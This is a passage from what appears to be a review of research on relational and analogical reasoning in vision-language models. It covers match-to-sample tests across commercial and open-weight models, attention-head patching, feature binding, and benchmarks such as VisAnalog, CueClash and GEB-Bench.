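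One image can also contain several relational patterns, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. A photograph of a dog holding a camera could resemble pictures of other animals doing human things, or pictures of photographers at work. relsim gives the image a single embedding whatever it is compared with, and how a user could specify the intended pattern is still an open question.

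## Vision-language models on relational matching tests

Nguyen and colleagues built relsim on a *vision-language model*, a large model that takes images and text together and produces text. Researchers can also give such a model an analogy problem directly. They don't have to mark parts, write statements or train the model on similar problems, because its makers already trained it on a vast amount of general material. Any relation it uses must come from the pixels and that earlier training.

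### Choosing between the pattern and the objects

Minegishi and colleagues gave 21 models a version of the *relational match-to-sample* test, which psychologists use with children and apes. The model sees two sample images and learns a nonsense name for them, such as XXX. For example, one sample might show three blue circles that are small, large and small, and the other three red triangles with the same pattern of sizes. The model is then asked which of two new images is also an XXX. One shows three green squares, again small, large and small. The other reuses a blue circle and two red triangles from the samples, but their sizes don't follow the pattern.

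The green squares are the *relational match*, and the reused shapes are the *object match*. Neither choice is strictly wrong, so Minegishi and colleagues report how often a model picks the relational match and treat that rate as a measure of preference. Apes and young children initially tend to choose the object match.

In the main test, every sample shows three objects of the same shape. Their colours follow one of five patterns (all the same, first two the same, outer two the same, last two the same, all different), and their sizes follow one of the same five, which makes 25 relations. With three colours and three sizes, there are 27 × 27 = 729 ways to colour and size the objects. Each model was given every problem twice with the options swapped, so a model that always answered "Image A" would score 50%.

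| Model | Relational match, direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Gemma-4, smallest (E2B) | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| Gemma-4, largest (31B) | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3, 8B | 28.9% | 51.7% |
| InternVL3, largest (38B) | 100% | 98.8% |
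| Qwen3.5, smallest (0.8B) | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 89.3% | 85.3% |

The first five models are commercial and the rest have public weights. A number followed by B gives a model's size in billions of parameters. GPT-5.4-mini's 32% is well below half, which means it preferred the familiar objects. The smallest Qwen model's 50% more likely means it had no preference.

For the right-hand column, the researchers asked the models to think step by step before answering. On one problem where all three objects matched, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that both examples show three identical shapes in a row and chose accordingly. Researchers once typed similar descriptions into matching programs, but the model wrote this one from the pictures. Step-by-step reasoning helped most of the models that had preferred object matches, but it had almost no effect on the Qwen family, whose scores changed by −4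 to +5 points.

Larger models tended to choose the relational match more often, but the rate did not rise steadily with size. In the InternVL3 family, it was 50% for the two smallest models, 29% for the 8B model and 100% for the 38B model. Minegishi and colleagues interpret this as a shift from no preference in small models to matching objects in medium ones and matching patterns in large ones, and they compare the trend to children's development. The comparison is loose because the larger models are separately trained networks, not later stages of the smaller ones.

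The results also depended on the number of objects per scene. InternVL3's 14B model picked the relational match 10% of the time with two objects and 83% with twenty. GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from about 48% with two objects to 23% with three, then rose to 67% with twenty. A longer row makes the pattern more obvious and each object less distinctive.

Small random changes to the objects' colours and sizes lowered the models' scores. Under the strongest changes, Gemma-4's 26B model fell from about 100% to 92%, and the smaller E4B from about 75% to 50%. Part of that drop is due to ambiguous colours, since the strongest changes made some objects hard to classify by eye, such as a green one close to yellow. In a cleaner version of the test, which varied only the sizes and kept every object within its size class, E4B fell from 78% to 69%.

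The strongest models score at ceiling on these patterns, so their results can't be used to rank them. Minegishi and colleagues therefore added a relation based on number. Sample 1 might show three red squares and sample 2 three blue triangles, with three green circles as the relational match and five red squares as the object match. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose by number 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93% and GPT-5.4 82.5%. Gemma-4's 26B model, which was nearly perfect on colour and size, did so only 57% of the time. In Gentner's terms, a count is closer to an attribute of the whole group than to a relation among its members, so the drop may reflect difficulty with counting more than with analogy.

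Models could have used shape as a shortcut, because the samples and the relational match each used a single shape while the object match mixed shapes. When the researchers rebuilt the object match with one shape, the results of six models that had mostly chosen by relation changed by at most two points.

The design is still limited because all 25 relations depend only on which objects are alike. Small-large-small and large-small-large count as the same pattern, so a model never has to identify which object is larger. The test resembles the ABA tasks that Webb and colleagues gave their symbol-binding network, and it doesn't measure whether a model can distinguish larger-than(a, b) from larger-than(b, a).

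OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. Results for some of them exist on other relational tests, which come up below.

### Comparing layers and swapping heads

To find out how a model arrives at its choice, Minegishi and colleagues looked at its layers. Each layer rewrites the embeddings it receives from the layer before. At every layer the researchers took the embedding at the end of each of the four images and computed the cosine for all six pairs. They then checked whether the six numbers looked more like an ideal object matcher's or an ideal relation matcher's. The cosines here are invented:

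| Pair | Early layer | Late layer | Object pattern | Relation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 and sample 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample 1 and relational match | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Sample 1 and object match | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sample 2 and relational match | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Sample 2 and object match | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Relational match and object match | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

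The early layer correlates at 0.97 with the object pattern and −0.69 with the relation pattern, and the reverse holds for the late layer.

In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, the object score stayed high and the relation score stayed negative at every layer. In the 4B and 9B models, the object score was higher in the early layers, but the relation score overtook it about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model. Models that chose by relation still matched on surface features, but later layers overrode this. Adding objects to the scenes widened the gap in favour of relations in five of six models.

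These curves are hard to interpret for two reasons. The two ideal patterns correlate at −0.5, so a layer that groups images by objects will tend to get a low relation score automatically. The model also reads the images in order, so it may compare each test image with the samples while processing it. The late layers could then be recording the result of that comparison rather than a description of each scene.

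Correlation with a pattern doesn't show that a layer affects the answer, so the researchers also intervened on *attention heads*. These are small components, many in each layer, that decide which earlier parts of the input to read from and pass information along. The method, called *patching*, goes like this:

1. Run the model on a problem where the relational match is Image A.
2. Run it again with the options swapped, so that the relational match is Image B.
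3. Take one head's output from the second run, at the point where the model is about to answer, and put it into the first run.
4. Measure how far the model's leaning towards A over B changes.

A drop in the model's preference for the relational choice means the head supported that choice, and a rise means it supported the object match. In Gemma-4's 26B model, most heads had almost no effect. One in a layer close to the output cut the odds of the relational answer to a little over a third, and one around the middle raised them. In five other models, a few heads also accounted for most of the relational effect, and the strongest was always in the second half of the network.

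Swapping the options changes the letter of the answer as well as the position of the pattern, so a head that only carried "the answer is B" would look like a relational head. This is a concern for the two largest Gemma models, where the strongest head is within two layers of the end. Consistent with this possibility, removing the three strongest relational heads from the 26B model lowered the accuracy of its direct answers from 100% to exactly 50%, which is what a model scores when it gives the same letter every time. If the object matcher had determined the answers instead, accuracy should have fallen towards zero.

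The same damaged model returned to 100% when it wrote out its reasoning, so it doesn't need those heads in that setting. Minegishi and colleagues leave open how it does the task without them.

They also removed the heads while the two largest Gemma models worked on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The answer is a whole grid, so removing a head that carried only the letter A or B should make no difference. In both models, removing the three relational heads lowered the share of correct cells more than removing three random heads did. This is the best evidence that the heads do something more general than pick a letter. But removing most heads has little effect, and three heads chosen for their large effect on one task might well matter on many tasks, whether or not they involve relations. A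 control task that needs no relations would help separate the two explanations.

There is decent evidence that late layers of these networks group scenes by a shared pattern across different objects, and that some identifiable components contribute to the choice. There is no evidence yet that the networks represent relations as statements with separate roles that a matching program could use. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports something closer to this in models working on text alone. Early attention heads turn words into abstract variables based on how the words are related, and later heads predict the next variable in the sequence.

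### Keeping features with the right object

A model that mixes up which shape is red cannot make use of a relation between a red square and a blue circle. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested four commercial models, all now long out of date, on tasks that psychologists use to study how features are matched to objects. In one task, the model had to say whether a green L was present. When the target was the only object of its colour, every model was perfect regardless of the number of other objects. When the other objects were red Ls and green Ts, which each share a feature with the target, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number rose. People who have to answer at a glance show a similar pattern.

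Campbell and colleagues then gave the models a match-to-sample problem in two forms, with all the pairs of objects in one image or with each pair in its own image. GPT-4v solved 91% of the problems with one image and 99% with separate images. Its accuracy on the simpler task of naming the relation within a pair rose from 80% to 91%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved every analogy in both forms. Gemini Ultra 1.5 solved 56% with one image and 60% with separate images, so crowding can't have been its main problem. Separating the pairs does part of the perceptual work for the model, as separate input channels did for the networks that judged same and different. Minegishi and colleagues always used separate images, which is the easier form.

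The cause appears to be the trade-off that Hummel and Holyoak described. Separate codes for every combination keep objects apart, while shared features generalise but are easily mixed up. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compared both schemes with the embeddings of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. The shared-feature scheme fitted better, with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.63 for separate codes. When the model searched for a target, its attention also went mainly to the wrong objects that shared a feature with the target.

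LISA uses timing to solve the problem. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that another open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, uses location. They showed it a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one, and had it finish the caption. In the middle layers the embedding recorded where the missing object was, and it recorded the object's colour and shape only in later layers. One set of attention heads computes the position, and another uses it to look up the features.

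To test this, Assouel and colleagues changed the internal labels that the second set of heads uses to search. They added the average difference between two positions to one object's labels and subtracted it from the other's. This effectively swapped the two objects' addresses without changing the picture. When asked for the colour of the first shape, the model gave the colour of the second 93% to 99% of the time. The position acts rather like a variable, since the same address works whatever object is there.

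Errors came from weak addresses, meaning the model's position information for the objects. On a four-by-four grid, the model completed 79% of captions correctly when the objects had distinct colours and shapes, and 59% when they shared them. Replacing the position information in the shared-feature scenes with the average from the distinct-feature scenes raised accuracy to 70%, closing about half of the gap. It is still unclear why shared features weaken the addresses, and the evidence comes from one fairly small model.

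Haputhanthri and colleagues tried to remedy this by training models to write down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. They compared these with models trained to answer immediately. Both kinds learned to search for a target in scenes that contained only one, but only the models that listed the objects could handle scenes with several targets, which ought to be easier. When models trained to count at most ten objects were tested on eleven to fifteen, the accuracy of those that answered immediately fell to 0%. The lists are more or less structured descriptions of the scenes, but a program supplied the correct lists during training, and the researchers doubt that this would be feasible across a wide range of tasks.

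Researchers disagree about how much object binding today's vision networks achieve unaided. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) concludes that it does emerge, while *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) describes vision models as markedly worse at it than the brain and proposes a way to measure how much information a representation contains about which objects are present. Both can be right if the embeddings contain the binding information but the rest of the model uses it badly.

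### Extracting a relation and applying it

Tests with photographs can check whether a model fails at finding a relation or at using it. In *VisAnalog*, Li, Chickering and colleagues (2026) edit a photograph A to get B, for instance by turning it upside down and shifting its colours, and then apply the same edits to an unrelated photograph C. The model sees A, B and C and answers a multiple-choice question about the hidden result D, such as where the lettering on an aircraft ends up and what colour it is. The test has 617 questions, each involving one to four edits.

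| Solver | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 4 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-o3 | 77.4% | 66.0% | 49.0% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 49.7% | 48.4% | 29.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 51.3% | 32.1% | 21.7% | 26.7% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones. The human scores are based on ten questions per column, answered by two people who knew the list of possible edits.

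Li and colleagues then gave two open models the edits in words along with C, which removes the need to work them out. For InternVL3.5 the results were:

| What the model receives | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 4 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 51.3% | 32.1% | 21.7% | 26.7% |
| C and the edits in words | 70.8% | 70.4% | 62.4% | 53.3% |
| D itself | 80.5% | 79.2% | 77.7% | 80.0% |

With up to three edits, most of the shortfall came from failing to see what had changed between A and B. With four, errors in applying the edits contributed as much as errors in finding them. A much simpler program, something like Kunda and colleagues' image-transforming program, could find the edits by trying all of the fewer than 700 possible combinations on A and keeping the one that gives B. So the relations in this test are easy to extract by comparing pixels by brute force, and these models don't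 appear to have that ability.

Newer models have the same weakness on a different kind of relation. *CueClash* (2026) tests judgements about objects in three dimensions, in scenes where the flat picture can suggest the wrong answer. The figures in brackets are the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between questions where the flat picture suggests the right answer and questions where it misleads. A solver that always followed the flat picture would score 50%, with a gap of 100.

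| Model | Image | Image and coordinates | Coordinates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% (21) | 96% (5) | 96% (6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% (35) | 94% (4) | 92% (6) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82% (25) | 93% (5) | 93% (4) |

All three models judge the relations well when given the objects' coordinates as text, and adding the picture makes no difference for two of them. Asking the models to reason step by step changes little. The models therefore mostly struggle with extracting the objects' positions from the picture, a step that hand-coded input let earlier models skip.

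Finding the relation isn't always what limits performance. *GEB-Bench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can match a picture to a story with the same abstract pattern, one of 25 such as recursion, tiling or bottleneck. For example, a wall of identical cubby holes might match a story that repeats one sentence template with different characters. With four stories to choose from, GPT-5.5 got 71.9% right and Gemini 3.8 Flash 66.2%. The earlier GPT-5.2 got 43.8%, so progress on this task has been quick.

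Both newer models named the picture's pattern correctly from four options about 88% of the time. Yet even when a model had labelled the picture and every story correctly, each one individually, it still made a substantial number of wrong matches. In the cubby-hole example, Gemini 3.8 Flash had every label right but picked a story with alternating speakers. A matching program that started from those labels couldn't make that mistake. A weakness of this result is that GPT-5.5 wrote the stories and may have had an advantage in reading them.

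*ARCANA* (2026) tests whether models can state the analogy behind each of 200 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 recognised it in 75. GPT 5.2 described a puzzle based on a Newton's cradle as "Pipe insertion with opposite-side ejection", which captures what happens in the puzzle reasonably well but misses the resemblance to the cradle. Gemini 3 Pro recognised the cradle readily, but it also used the word "gravity" in 59 of the 200 tasks, compared with 7 in the human answers.

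### Analogies in text and in pictures

A vision-language model usually joins a vision network to a separately trained language model, and the two may organise concepts differently. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, tested this with the parallelogram rule that Peterson and colleagues examined for words. They took a standard set of word analogies, collected about five to ten photographs for each word, and averaged the photographs' embeddings to get a visual counterpart. This left 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts. They counted an analogy as found if the right answer was among the ten nearest concepts, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

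Every text model found more than 75% of the analogies, while every vision model found fewer than 45%. Many of the analogies concern facts that a photograph can't show, such as Paris being the capital of France. The gap shows that vision models arrange such facts less neatly than text models do, but it provides little evidence about relations that are visible in a picture, such as one object being inside another.

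Gideoni and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that no simple conversion between the two kinds of embedding can exist. If a linear map $T$ turns each embedding $v$ into $w$, then

$$v_A - v_B = v_C - v_D \;\Rightarrow\; w_A - w_B = w_C - w_D,$$

because $T$ preserves sums and differences. An analogy that holds in text must then hold in vision, and many don't. This rules out a linear map from text to vision. The part that connects the two in a vision-language model runs in the other direction, however, and a map from vision to text could in principle throw away whatever spoils the parallelogram. The argument is therefore weaker for real models than it looks.

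A model failed to recognise a concept that its vision network and language model had each learned when the concept was missing from the paired images and text used to connect them. Models built from better-matched components made fewer errors on several known weaknesses. Some apparent failures to reason about a picture may therefore come from poor conversion of visual information into a form the language model can use.

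### What is left to compare

Ichien and colleagues could train their networks and their part-based model on renderings of the same cars, but this kind of matched training isn't possible with GPT-5.4 or Claude. Their makers train them on an enormous range of text and images, and Campbell and colleagues note that outsiders don't know in detail what the training data of commercial models includes. It may well include articles about match-to-sample tests and Raven's matrices. A cognitive model with a few hand-written feature lists can't learn from the same data, and nobody can remove the data's influence from the large model to see what abilities remain.

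*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gives vision-language models the same multiple-choice questions as children aged five to twelve, in six tasks that include three-by-three matrices. Its data come from 1,547 children in Colombia, Canada and Germany. With that many answers, researchers can study which items are hard for whom, as Lovett and Forbus did with adults, and identify models that match the children's average score but fail on quite different items.

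Researchers can vary the input while keeping the model the same. *VisAnalog* and *CueClash* replace a picture with a list of edits or coordinates, and the difference in score estimates how much performance the model loses in reading the picture. This is close to the older contrast between models given hand-coded input and models given pixels, but within one system. With open models, researchers can also remove attention heads or train them further on data they control, as Haputhanthri and colleagues did.

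Vision-language models could also be compared with the Structure-Mapping Engine. A model can write out the objects and relations it finds in two pictures, and the engine can take those statements as input, so both would work from the same description, including any mistakes. If the engine found the right correspondences where the model's own answer was wrong, the error would be in the model's matching, as the *GEB-Bench* results suggest it sometimes is.
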